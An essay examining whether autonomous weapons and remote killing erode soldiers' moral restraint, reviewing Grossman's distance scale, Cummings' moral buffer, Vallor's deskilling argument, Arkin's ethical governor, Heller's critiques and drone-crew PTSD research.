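# Does distancing soldiers from killing through autonomous weapons erode moral restraint in war?

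## How could distance from killing weaken moral restraint?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already use systems that do this or come close. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) listed Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, and the armed sentry robots on South Korea's border with the North among the early steps in this direction. Much of the debate about such weapons concerns whether they can comply with the law and who answers for their mistakes. Critics also fear that soldiers will show less moral restraint the further machines take them from the killing. Moral restraint in war means holding back from killing that is unlawful, needless or avoidable, whether from feeling, judgment or discipline.

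People often confuse autonomous weapons with two other technologies. With a remotely controlled weapon, such as the American Predator or Reaper drone, a distant person chooses the target and when to attack. In AI-assisted targeting, software proposes targets and people approve or reject them; an ordinary aircraft or a raiding party may then carry out the attack. People usually describe the human role in terms of a decision "loop". A person in the loop must act before the weapon fires. A person on the loop watches and can veto. With people out of the loop, the weapon runs on its own after activation. These labels can make human control sound firmer than it is. Mary Cummings, then an engineer at MIT, described in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) how crews of US Army Patriot missile systems in the Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's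 solution. Although the crews were on the loop, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

A soldier's distance from killing can be physical, emotional or from the decision itself. Emotional distance is the degree to which the attacker has stopped seeing the target as a person, which can result from hatred as well as from viewing the target on a screen. Distance from the decision is greater when less of the choice to kill is the soldier's own. A drone pilot may sit thousands of miles from a man, watch him for hours on video and then decide to kill him. A soldier who switches on a sentry gun may stand a few hundred yards from the person it shoots, without having made any decision about that person in particular. Most of the older evidence concerns physical distance, so it only partly applies to autonomous weapons.

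The claim that distance erodes restraint combines three separate claims. The first is that users feel less reluctance before killing and less guilt afterwards, which interviews or measures of distress can test. The second is that users kill more readily or check less carefully, which can be tested only by looking at their behaviour, such as how often they fire or overrule a bad recommendation. The third is that the military profession loses moral skill over time, which would take comparisons across years and units to test. Any of these could be true without the others; for example, a soldier who feels no guilt may still check every target carefully.

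### Grossman's scale and the soldiers who did not fire

The best-known argument that distance makes killing easier is in *On Killing* (1995) by Dave Grossman, a former US Army Ranger and military psychologist. The book entered the curriculum at West Point. Grossman holds that most people intensely resist killing other people, and that this resistance weakens as range increases. His scale, which Cummings reproduces, runs from hand-to-hand fighting through knife, bayonet, rifle and grenade to the sniper and finally the bomber and the artillery gun. He found a significant number of refusals to fire at the closest ranges but virtually none at the longest. Grossman also includes emotional distance, which can come from racial or cultural difference, a sense of moral superiority, or the screens and thermal sights of what he calls "Nintendo warfare".

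For the near end of the distance scale, Grossman relies heavily on S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), Marshall asserted, as American Heritage summarised it, that no more than a fifth of American infantrymen in a given action, and generally as few as 15 percent, ever fired their weapons. Grossman stresses that the others were not cowards. In a passage that Martin quotes in the *Eastern Shore Post*, Grossman writes that they did not run or hide, and often took greater risks to rescue comrades or carry messages.

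Grossman also cites the muskets recovered after the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863. Hely (2025), in *Mystery of the 27,574 muskets collected at Gettysburg*, quotes figures showing that nearly 90 percent of them were still loaded, 12,000 held more than one charge, and 6,000 held between three and ten. Grossman takes this as a sign that soldiers pretended to be busy loading to avoid shooting. But a soldier hit while waiting to fire would also drop a loaded musket, and a frightened man might not notice, in the noise of battle, that his first charge had failed to fire before he loaded a second. The sociologist Randall Collins, whose book led Hely to the figures, uses them to argue that face-to-face violence causes great stress and tension. If he is right, distance might make killing easier by calming the shooter, even if people have no inborn refusal to kill.

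Marshall's numbers have even weaker support. He claimed to have questioned some 400 companies fresh from combat, but Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, found nothing in the records to support this. The History News Network quotes his conclusion that the systematic data "appears to have been an invention". For *S. L. A. Marshall’s Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, who as a young officer in Korea in 1953 had escorted Marshall to several of his group interviews. Brennan remembered that Marshall asked open questions and took a few cryptic notes, and that the subject of who had fired came up only incidentally. Chambers concluded that the famous figure "was probably a guess". A wartime colleague defended Marshall in American Heritage, writing that the statistics were Marshall's own but that a large share of American soldiers were indeed not aggressive.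 The colleague's experience gives his impression some weight, but an impression isn't enough evidence for a curve.

In *Killing for their Country*, the Canadian military historian Robert Engen (2012) also rejects Grossman's appeal to a general animal inhibition against killing one's own kind, because chimpanzees, wolves and lions all do it. Engen cites reports from several armies that troops in support roles behind the lines hate the enemy more and commit more atrocities than combat soldiers do. These reports count against a strong natural resistance to killing, but they also suggest that distance from the fighting can go with less restraint even without new technology. Engen thinks that whatever reluctance people have is ethical in origin and comes from upbringing and culture. If so, an army can teach it, and presumably can also let it lapse.

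### Close killing, distant killing and guilt

For *In The Presence Of Mine Enemies*, the historian Joanna Bourke (1998) read more than 200 sets of letters and diaries by British, American and Australian servicemen from the two world wars and Vietnam. Some of the men enjoyed killing at close range, so closeness did not restrain them. One man, after watching comrades die, "really loved bloody killing, couldn't get enough". In *The Intimacy of Killing*, Sharlet (2005) quotes another who told his sweetheart that he thought of her with every man he got "under the ribs". Bourke (2000) argues in *An intimate history of killing* that war encourages such pleasure in ordinary, gentle people.

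Distance also did not reliably make soldiers see the enemy as less human. Most of the soldiers never saw the people they killed, and in the First World War bayonets caused less than half of one percent of wounds. Yet Bourke found that men insisted on picturing an individual victim. She told Sharlet that artillery officers described their killing as if they had done it with a bayonet. The American bomber pilot Frank Elkins wrote in his diary that he was deeply ashamed of his own lack of emotion.

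Even so, one of Bourke's own findings favours Grossman. Among American aircrews, B-52 crews, who flew highest, felt the least remorse, fighter-bomber crews felt more, and helicopter gunship crews, who flew lowest and could see their victims clearly, felt the most. This is decent evidence that distant users feel less, but little evidence that they kill more, because Bourke also found that remorse helped soldiers to carry on, rather than restraining them as people expect, by reassuring them that they were still decent men. In one account from Vietnam, a soldier looked at a wounded child, thought of his own sister at the same age, and fired. If Bourke is right, a weapon that spares its user guilt may not remove much restraint.

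The letters and diaries Bourke uses show how men described killing to themselves and to people at home, and she says plainly that the book is not about "the truth" of combat. Nobody can tell from these sources how common pleasure in killing was, or compare rates of restraint at different ranges.

### Cummings' moral buffer

Grossman's scale describes weapons that a person aims and fires, whereas Cummings considered weapons that a person controls through a computer. She used the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance, created by an interface or by automation, that lowers the user's sense of responsibility. She distinguishes it from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for suspending self-censure in order to do something reprehensible. The buffer is an artifact or process that makes disengagement easier.

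The argument starts with remoteness, and Cummings' main example is missiles that an operator can fire from over 1,000 miles away and redirect in flight within minutes. She compares the operator to the subjects of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, in which an experimenter told subjects to give electric shocks to a "learner" (in fact an actor). Thirty-five percent refused when the learner was out of sight, compared with 70 percent when the learner was in view. Engen uses the same experiments against Grossman, since about 30 percent of subjects went on to what they believed was a lethal shock even while holding the learner down. Both readings are fair, because proximity made subjects much more likely to refuse, but a large minority still obeyed.

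A friendly display can make killing feel more remote. Cummings gives the example of a military mission-planning program whose help feature is a happy cartoon dog. She suggests that such an innocuous companion could detach planners from the deaths their plans will cause. She also argues that making the task feel more fun is the wrong way to relieve planners' stress.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues that Cummings cites, people watched gauges while doing a tracking task, with an automated aid to prompt them. Of 40 participants, 39 followed wrong prompts, although other indications contradicted the aid and they could have checked. Alone, this is a failure of attention that can happen to a conscientious person. It becomes a moral issue when users also stop thinking of the result as their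 own doing.

Cummings argues that distance can weaken moral restraint when people treat the machine as an authority. Airline pilots ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" In interviews, 29 computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. People feel less responsible in groups than when working alone, and Cummings thinks the computer probably becomes another member of the group, which people can partly blame. Her clearest example is APACHE, a system that helps hospitals judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only for consultation, but if it is usually right and the staff are overworked, its recommendation can become the default. A doctor can then say that the computer made the decision to end life support. A commander with a targeting system might reason the same way, and might retarget a missile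 in minutes without the deliberation that months of planning once allowed.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments support automation bias, but Cummings did not test her conjecture about the effect of the cartoon dog, and her account of physical distance relies on Grossman's scale, which has weak foundations. A later study by Skitka's group suggests that organisations can weaken the buffer, since people who had to justify their performance in a flight simulator made fewer automation errors. In all of Cummings' cases, a person accepts, rejects or redirects something. With a fully autonomous weapon, the buffer would have to affect whoever activates it, perhaps hours before any particular target comes into view.

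### What happens to the profession

A soldier's restraint also depends on training and example, and in *War without virtue?* Robert Sparrow (2013) asked how remotely controlled weapons would affect these. He set autonomous weapons aside as a different problem. He considered four martial virtues: courage, loyalty, honour and mercy. Drone pilots face no bodily danger, so they have no occasion for physical courage and little for the loyalty shown through risk and sacrifice. Honour, the concern to live up to one's ideals, depends partly on how one appears to others, and pilots never meet the enemy soldiers or civilians whose respect might matter. Mercy means sparing, out of compassion, someone whom one could justifiably kill. Sparrow doubts that an image on a screen can sustain that compassion, and he fears that pilots who repeatedly watch people die in detail may grow callous.

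Sparrow concedes that drone pilots, being safe, can pause and think, that fear and hatred affect them less, and that recording missions discourages illegal orders. They may therefore behave better than soldiers on the ground while having less of the character that armies have relied on. Jesse Kirkpatrick objected that operators do run risks, such as psychological harm, which take courage to face. Sparrow replied in *Martial and Moral Courage in Teleoperated Warfare* that people in jobs very unlike soldiering face the same risks. According to Olsthoorn in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, the dominant view within the military is that drones differ little from high-altitude bombing. Sparrow accepts much of this comparison, but he worries that wars will still need soldiers on the ground, and that a force used to riskless fighting will lack the virtues those soldiers need.

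Vallor's argument does cover autonomous weapons. Moral deskilling is her term for the loss of moral skill when people no longer practise the judgments that build it, and the reasoning goes like this:

- Virtues such as courage or compassion are habits of character. They require moral skill, meaning the ability to see what a situation demands, though skill alone does not make a person virtuous.
- People acquire the skill by making such judgments repeatedly, with good models to follow and mistakes to learn from. Classes and textbooks cannot replace this, and she doubts that simulators carry enough moral gravity.
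- Automation takes away the occasions, since the machine now judges whom to attack, when and with how much force.
- Supervising the machine does not restore them. A supervisor may have a fraction of a second to use a veto and dozens or hundreds of machines to watch. To overrule a decision well, a person must also have made decisions of that kind, and in an automated force fewer and fewer people will have done so.

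Armies could therefore lose moral skill even with a human on the loop. Vallor thinks this would be a real loss even if the roboticist Ronald Arkin is right that machines could fight more lawfully than people. She answers the objection that soldiers rarely have time to reflect by arguing that practice is what makes quick judgment possible. She would prefer to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and elsewhere to use AI to inform soldiers or give them feedback on their decisions. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, she allows that technology could raise moral skill as well as lower it, and calls deskilling an empirical question that depends on how people use a given technology. Her evidence for soldiers is an analogy with machinists and nurses, so her argument establishes that there is a risk but not how large it is.

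In *Tools of war and virtue*, Sigurd Hovd (2023) argues that the premise about practice holds only if military virtue is distinct from other virtue and can be learned only in war. He objects that most soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, and that if virtue in war could be learned only through combat, civilians would have no standing to judge their own armed forces. Vallor's model of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between US troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a disciplined family that denounced racism in segregated Georgia, and to his time in a church and the Boy Scouts. A person with that upbringing could plausibly bring the same conscience to supervising machines. This seems right as far as it goes, but it doesn't address Vallor's point about speed, since even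 someone with a good conscience has little chance to consult it in a fraction of a second.

Hovd instead expects the loss to occur in what the institution is able to notice and do. Soldiers act well through roles, rules and equipment, and a change in these can leave the same people less able to act well, much as a change in the rules of basketball can make a good player ordinary. In his example, the American drone campaign, drones reduced the money, training and political risk that air power required, so the government could use far more of it. Officials defended the strikes as limited and the technology as legally nothing new. Hovd argues that they considered the weapon in the abstract and so missed what the scale of its use meant for civilians living under constant watch and threat. Autonomous weapons could extend that scale much further because they do not each need a pilot. He therefore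 looks for deskilling first among military leaders, who are responsible for the whole campaign. Records of what leaders approved, how often and on what grounds would be better evidence of it than interviews with operators, which would miss it.

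## Could machines without fear or anger kill with more restraint than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, whose research on military robots the US Army partly funded, thinks soldiers have less restraint to lose than arguments about its erosion assume. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that machines could eventually obey international humanitarian law better than human soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to behave perfectly. This law governs armed conflict and includes duties to spare civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

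### Arkin's evidence about soldiers

His main evidence is an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq, which the US Army Surgeon General's office ran in 2006. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. The main figures also appear in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*.

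Angry soldiers were about twice as likely as calm ones to mistreat noncombatants, and those who had lost a team member committed more violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that misconduct also became more common as stress rose. The survey supports Arkin's view that emotion and misconduct are linked, but it is much weaker evidence about killing, because the 10 percent figure covers kicks and broken property, and many of the other questions measured only opinions.

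Arkin then lists explanations that military writers have given for war crimes. Some concern the soldier's state of mind, such as a wish for revenge after heavy losses, frustration, immaturity, and pleasure in the power to kill. Others concern the organisation, such as weak leadership, poor training, unclear orders, a poorly defined enemy, and pressure for a high body count. A machine does not seek revenge. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot first. Arkin adds that machines could combine more information faster and avoid the human habit of bending new information to fit expectations. He thinks this habit helped lead the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

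The organisational causes are harder to remove. A machine will carry out a bad order or pursue a body count at least as reliably as a soldier, and whoever sets its targeting criteria can build those causes into it.

Arkin accepts that distance numbs people. He cites Grossman on the lack of regret about killing at long range, and describes drone strikes flown from Nevada as a form of "numbed killing". He concludes that someone must restrain the technology itself, in effect moving restraint from the person to the weapon.

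### The ethical governor

Arkin's group built a prototype of such a restraint and called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out. It works roughly as follows:

1. The robot's sensors assign each possible target to a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the governor blocks the shot, and the robot can manoeuvre for a better look.
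2. The governor compares the proposed shot with a list of prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. One of them forbids attacks near cultural landmarks. A single match blocks the shot.
3. At least one of the mission's rules must also require force in this situation. Without such a rule the robot does not fire, even if nothing forbids it.
4. The governor searches through the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would neutralise the target with the least surrounding harm. If the harm is still too great for the target's military value, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if none will do, it does not fire.

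When the governor blocks a shot, it reports the reason so that the robot or its commander can replan. Changing the rules that encode the law of war requires two-key permission, although the design also allows operator overrides.

This design is attractive because the robot fires only when every condition for firing is met, whereas a soldier who fears for his life may shoot unless something stops him. But the design depends on the sensors having classified the target correctly, which Arkin's group called a major assumption. Arkin described the work as "baby-steps" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. His laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation.

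Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, objects that whether someone is a legitimate target often depends on context. In many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, children climb on old tanks in playgrounds, and a gravely wounded soldier may look like one lying in ambush. Arkin suggested that a human could monitor the robot's reasoning and step in. Sparrow replies that waiting for a human would slow the weapon and make it depend on a radio link, and that a machine unable to judge hard cases could not reliably recognise them either. AI has improved so much since he wrote this in 2016 that his doubts about what computers could do are now weaker. Even then he allowed that machines might prove more reliable than people against ships, tanks or aircraft in a limited area.

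Arkin supports these weapons only if they obey the law better than soldiers do in comparable circumstances. If they did, he thinks there might even be a moral duty to use them. Meanwhile he supports a moratorium, and in 2013 he backed a call for one from Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Arkin (2015) added that he was not averse to a ban if the machines could not reduce noncombatant casualties. He would confine them to narrow tasks, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, in wars between states rather than counterinsurgencies, and keep soldiers beside them. Umbrello, De Bellis and Torres go further and argue that sufficiently ethical machines should replace people in war altogether.

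Arkin's limits are sensible, but they weaken his evidence, because the misconduct in his survey took place in Iraq, in the kind of war he would keep the machines out of.

### Heller's idealised soldier

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally and keeps anger and fear in check. He says no such soldier exists, citing decades of psychological research. In one study, 59 percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Simulated combat stress impaired the mental performance of Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than alcohol intoxication does. When researchers made police officers anxious, the officers' rate of wrong decisions about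 whether to shoot almost doubled, to nearly 20 percent. Heller also cites American and Canadian military research that found little hope of removing such biases through training.

He also cites estimates that misidentification caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq combined. If these are right, the best argument for machines depends less on preventing atrocities than Arkin's writing suggests, because better sensors and steadier decisions might save more people than the absence of rage would.

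Heller is right that many critics hold machines to a standard that soldiers don't meet. But most of his examples involve exhausted or frightened people at the scene. A rested drone crew in no danger already has some of the machine's advantages and can still use human judgment. An army deciding whether to buy autonomous weapons should compare them with that crew as well as with a terrified infantryman. Heller claims only that machines are likely to comply with the law better in time, not that they already do.

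Sparrow rejects the average soldier as a standard for judging machines. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing out that others kill three. Soldiers are free to obey the law, so we expect them to, even if they often fail. Still, Sparrow concedes that if machines would kill fewer noncombatants, this would be a strong consequentialist argument for using them.

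### Mercy and refusal

Emotion also stops people from killing. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes how a girl of five or six with a few goats circled his sniper team in Afghanistan, and the men realised that she was scouting for the Taliban. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her, but Scharre believes that the law of war would have allowed it, so a machine that followed only the law might have fired.

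Heller replies to such arguments that compassion does nothing to prevent mistaken killings and has little effect on someone firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away. He also argues that soldiers massacre civilians often enough to make their capacity for mercy a poor safeguard, and that sparing an enemy can endanger a soldier's own side. At Anzio in the Second World War, a German wandered into view and British soldiers scared him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were.

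Engineers could add a rule against firing on children, because a governor's rules can be stricter than the law. But someone would have to think of the rule in advance, and Scharre's men needed no such rule to spare the girl with the goats. In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, retired US Army colonel Anthony Pfaff argues that mercy depends on the human ability to find relevant reasons while making the decision.

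Soldiers can also refuse an order. Heller replies that engineers could make a weapon unable to attack anything it identifies as civilian, and that soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. He may well be right about the typical soldier. But the engineers work for the government that gives the orders, so a government that wanted a massacre could leave out that restriction and would then need far fewer people to cooperate.

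### Atrocity without passion

Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that Arkin's side has looked at only one kind of atrocity, because people can also kill on a vast scale through categories and routines, without being angry. In the Boer War, British forces under Herbert Kitchener swept the countryside in systematic drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara treated the body count as a measure of progress, which gave troops a reason to count almost anyone as an enemy. The Nazi camps classified prisoners with coloured triangles. Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally close to genocide.

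Renic and Schwarz think systematic killing degrades both the target and the killer. The target is reduced to a pattern in data, with no chance to show that the category does not fit. To explain the effect on the killer, they use three processes described by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Authorisation lets people leave the moral question to a higher authority, which may now be a computer. Routinisation divides the work so that people rarely have to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation removes the victim's claim to moral concern and makes the killer less of an independent moral actor. Some of this resembles Cummings' moral buffer and Vallor's deskilling, but Renic and Schwarz are concerned with moral agency more broadly, including whether commanders and operators can understand what they are doing, recognise a reason to stop and act on it.

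Heller replies that the weapon only carries out targeting rules that people chose, so those people remain the moral agents. Renic and Schwarz call this true but incomplete, because engineers train AI systems on data instead of writing out every response. A commander may therefore not know exactly what the system will treat as an enemy.

The historical cases are good evidence that removing anger is not enough to prevent atrocities. They don't show that calm systems generally kill more people than angry soldiers do, because in each case leaders had already chosen aims or measures of success that encouraged indiscriminate killing. Arkin himself lists body counts among the causes of atrocities. The choice of targeting criteria and measures of success therefore matters at least as much as the emotions of whoever fires.

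### Judgment, responsibility and respect

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that lawful killing requires human judgment. Humanitarian law, he writes in a passage Heller quotes, "presupposes that combatants will be human agents". Heller replies that much targeting doesn't require deep understanding. An enemy soldier in uniform is normally a lawful target unless he has surrendered or is out of action, and identifying a uniform is a task for object recognition.

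This answer works less well for proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Sparrow explains that the number of civilian deaths an attack may knowingly cause depends on what it would achieve, what alternatives exist and whether there will be another chance. A commander could settle some of these questions before launch, at least for a weapon that operates briefly in a small area. But accuracy alone would not satisfy Asaro, who objects to machines making the judgment and sees killing without human judgment as an affront to human dignity.

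Sparrow's best-known objection is the responsibility gap. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, set out the argument from his 2007 paper as follows. Waging war is permissible only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths we cause. With a highly autonomous weapon, we could not justly blame the programmer, the commander or the machine, and there is nobody else to blame, so using it is wrong.

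Heller replies that courts can convict anyone who deliberately or recklessly uses such a weapon to commit a war crime. They can also convict commanders who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, even if nobody can name the culprit. When a human soldier kills a civilian by honest mistake, nobody is guilty of a war crime either. Sparrow now accepts that his argument probably depends on a richer kind of autonomy than some weapons in development have. The gap therefore looks small for weapons that predictably carry out their user's intentions, and more serious for those whose choices even their makers can't predict.

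Sparrow's later argument concerns respect for the person killed. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and attack him for reasons that apply to him. If a robot selects the target, nobody seems to have decided whether this particular man should live or die.

Existing weapons are an obvious difficulty for this view. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know who is there, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. Heller adds artillery barrages, which soldiers aim at an area, and a homing torpedo in service since the 1960s that seeks any submarine within range. If these weapons are compatible with respect, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon could not be. Sparrow accepts much of this and appeals instead to convention. People share an understanding that mutilating a corpse is disrespectful,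 and he thinks most of them feel the same about sending a robot to kill. He admits that this makes the case against autonomous weapons weaker than critics might like.

Skerker and colleagues suggest another basis for the objection. They argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other agents who can understand the value of a life, so a commander cannot pass the permission to kill on to a machine. This distinguishes a robot from a missile that a person aims, but not obviously from a mine. Scharre, whom Pfaff quotes in The Strategy Bridge, doubts that enemies have ever had "the right to die a dignified death in war". Pfaff replies that what matters is whether a person made the decision. Yet he concludes that using a more precise machine can itself show respect, provided it puts nobody at greater risk. The comparison with missiles and artillery seems to defeat the claim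 that autonomous weapons are uniquely disrespectful, though someone could still hold that autonomous weapons, mines and area bombardment are all disrespectful.

Asaro's and Sparrow's main objections would stand even if users lost none of their restraint. If the officer who launches the weapon felt the full weight of killing and checked everything she could, Asaro could still object that no human judged this particular target, and Sparrow that sending a machine showed contempt for the person it killed. Studies of how soldiers feel or behave cannot settle these objections.

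### Risk and the number of attacks

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that it is wrong to order people to take potentially lethal risks that the mission does not require, so commanders have a duty to use a remote weapon if it can do the job as well. Heller extends this argument to autonomous weapons and says that demanding risk for the sake of honour would waste soldiers' lives.

The legal theorist Paul Kahn argues that soldiers may kill enemies who have done nothing personally wrong because each side threatens the other. If one side faces no danger, he argues, its killing starts to look like policing, and police may not shoot people merely for belonging to the other side. In *A Theory of the Drone*, the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou similarly argues that armed drones turn combat into a hunt, in which the prey cannot fight back.

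Heller points out that these arguments would also count against snipers and high-altitude bombers. Kahn's argument can also be answered more directly, because an enemy who cannot reach the robot's operator may still be about to kill civilians or other soldiers. His argument seems strongest when the target threatens nobody.

Risk also restrains governments. Voters turn against wars when their own soldiers die, and Heller cites experiments in which support also fell as foreign civilian deaths rose. Weapons that reduced both kinds of death would make war easier to start and to continue. Barack Obama said of the American drone programme, in an interview that Renic and Schwarz quote, that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". Heller considers the prospect of easier wars the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, but he does not think it justifies a ban, which would also put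 the soldiers of a country defending itself at greater risk.

Machines that act wrongly less often than soldiers could still carry out more wrongful attacks if commanders used them more. Suppose, for example, that soldiers act wrongly in 4 of every 100 attacks and machines in 1 of every 100. If commanders would order 100 attacks by soldiers but 500 by machines, because the machines are so cheap and safe to use, wrongful attacks would rise from 4 to 5.

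The total number of errors is the error rate multiplied by the number of attacks, so the machines do better only if attacks increase by a smaller factor than the error rate falls. In this example, the break-even point is 400 attacks. Lawful attacks would rise from 96 to 495, and they kill people too, including civilians whose deaths the law does not count as excessive. The example ignores the possibility that some of the extra attacks might replace heavier shelling or stop a massacre. But Arkin's condition compares a machine with a soldier in similar circumstances, so a weapon could meet it in every attack and still leave more civilians dead by the end of the war.

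## What do drone crews, experiments and AI-assisted targeting show?

Researchers have hardly studied soldiers who use fully autonomous weapons, so the evidence comes from drone crews, laboratory experiments, and officers who approve targets that software proposes. In nearly all of these cases, a person still decides on each attack. The evidence can therefore show how distance and automation affect that decision, but not what happens when no person makes it.

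### Drone crews and the "PlayStation mentality"

In 2010 Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor as UN special rapporteur, warned that people who kill through a screen from thousands of miles away might develop a "PlayStation mentality". Soldiers had similar suspicions. When the Pentagon announced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). The Pentagon soon cancelled the medal.

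If killing by drone felt like a game, crews should show little distress. A comparison in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (Petras, ten Oever and Jansma, 2016) seems to fit. About 4 percent of US Air Force drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), against 12 to 17 percent of Iraq and Afghanistan veterans who had been in close combat. The 4 percent comes from *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), a survey of 1,084 Predator and Reaper crew members in which 4.3 percent reported symptoms meeting the criteria for PTSD. That paper compared its result with a range of 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment, taken from earlier research.

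*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure for the US Army, 8.2 percent, but the study it cites, *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), doesn't contain that figure. That study followed 2,856 enlisted drone operators through Army records from 2012 to 2014. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 93 of them, or 3.26 percent, compared with 6.87 percent of other enlisted soldiers. After adjustment for age, time since combat and other differences, operators were still 34 percent less likely to receive a diagnosis at any given time.

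The Air Force and Army figures aren't directly comparable. The Air Force figure comes from an anonymous questionnaire that about half the crews answered, whereas the Army figure counts diagnoses, which soldiers who want to keep flying have a reason to avoid. In Air Force medical records, fewer than 1 percent of drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis. Many Army drones also carry no missiles, and the Army study did not separate operators who had killed from those who had only watched.

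Still, both studies suggest that drone crews suffer less PTSD than soldiers in close combat. Nelson and colleagues call the video-game explanation plausible, but they mention that calmer people may choose the job or that operators may hide their symptoms. A simpler explanation is that nobody is shooting at drone crews. Fear for one's own life is a major cause of PTSD, so a crew in Nevada could find killing just as terrible as an infantryman does and still develop the disorder less often.

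Much of the distress that crews report seems to come from their working hours. In the Air Force survey, people who worked more than 50 hours a week were over twice as likely to meet the symptom criteria as those who worked less. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014), based on another Air Force survey, reported high distress in 10.72 percent of crew members but severe PTSD symptoms in only 1.57 percent. The main sources of stress were short staffing, extra duties, shift work and long hours.

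Asaro's *The Labor of Surveillance and Bureaucratized Killing* (2013) describes the work of drone crews better than the comparison with gaming does. It treats them as workers in a bureaucracy who spend most of their time watching and occasionally kill. Long surveillance can make the people on the screen more familiar, but dividing the killing among several people and organising it into shifts can make it routine. These effects oppose each other, and a PTSD rate can't show which is stronger.

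Moral injury is more relevant to the question. The term means lasting guilt, shame or distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something one believes is wrong, and a person can have it without ever having been in danger. In 2015 four former American drone operators wrote an open letter, quoted by Utrecht University, about an institutional culture "callous to the death of children and other innocents". Their protest shows that distance had not permanently numbed these four, but their description suggests that distance, or something else about the programme, had numbed others in it. The accounts of four people who chose to speak out can't establish how common either response was. Congress has since ordered a study of drone operators and analysts, which DefenseScoop (2025) reported would cover moral injury as well as PTSD, depression and burnout.

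Even a good measure of moral injury would not show how restrained crews were, since the servicemen Bourke studied felt remorse and kept killing. None of these surveys recorded how often crews declined to fire, asked for another look or challenged an order.

Drone crews are also a poor guide to how people would use autonomous weapons, because the crews see so much. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues estimated that a full-time operator spends 30 to 50 hours a week on live surveillance of the battlefield. A crew may watch a man eat with his family before killing him, and then inspect the damage. An autonomous weapon could find and attack the same man without anyone having watched him. Its user might be spared the distress, but would also lose any reasons for mercy or doubt that watching would have given them. So even if drone crews proved to be well restrained, people who launch a weapon and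 read a report afterwards might not be.

### Killing ladybirds in the next room

Psychologists can't have volunteers kill people, so Abraham Rutchick and colleagues asked them to kill ladybirds with a remote-controlled machine. The machine was fake and no insects died, but most participants believed it was real. Participants in the same room as the machine tried to kill fewer insects than those who operated it from elsewhere, Pacific Standard reported in *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. Telling the remote group that the machine was in another state, rather than another room, made no significant difference, so the number of miles may matter much less than being out of the room.

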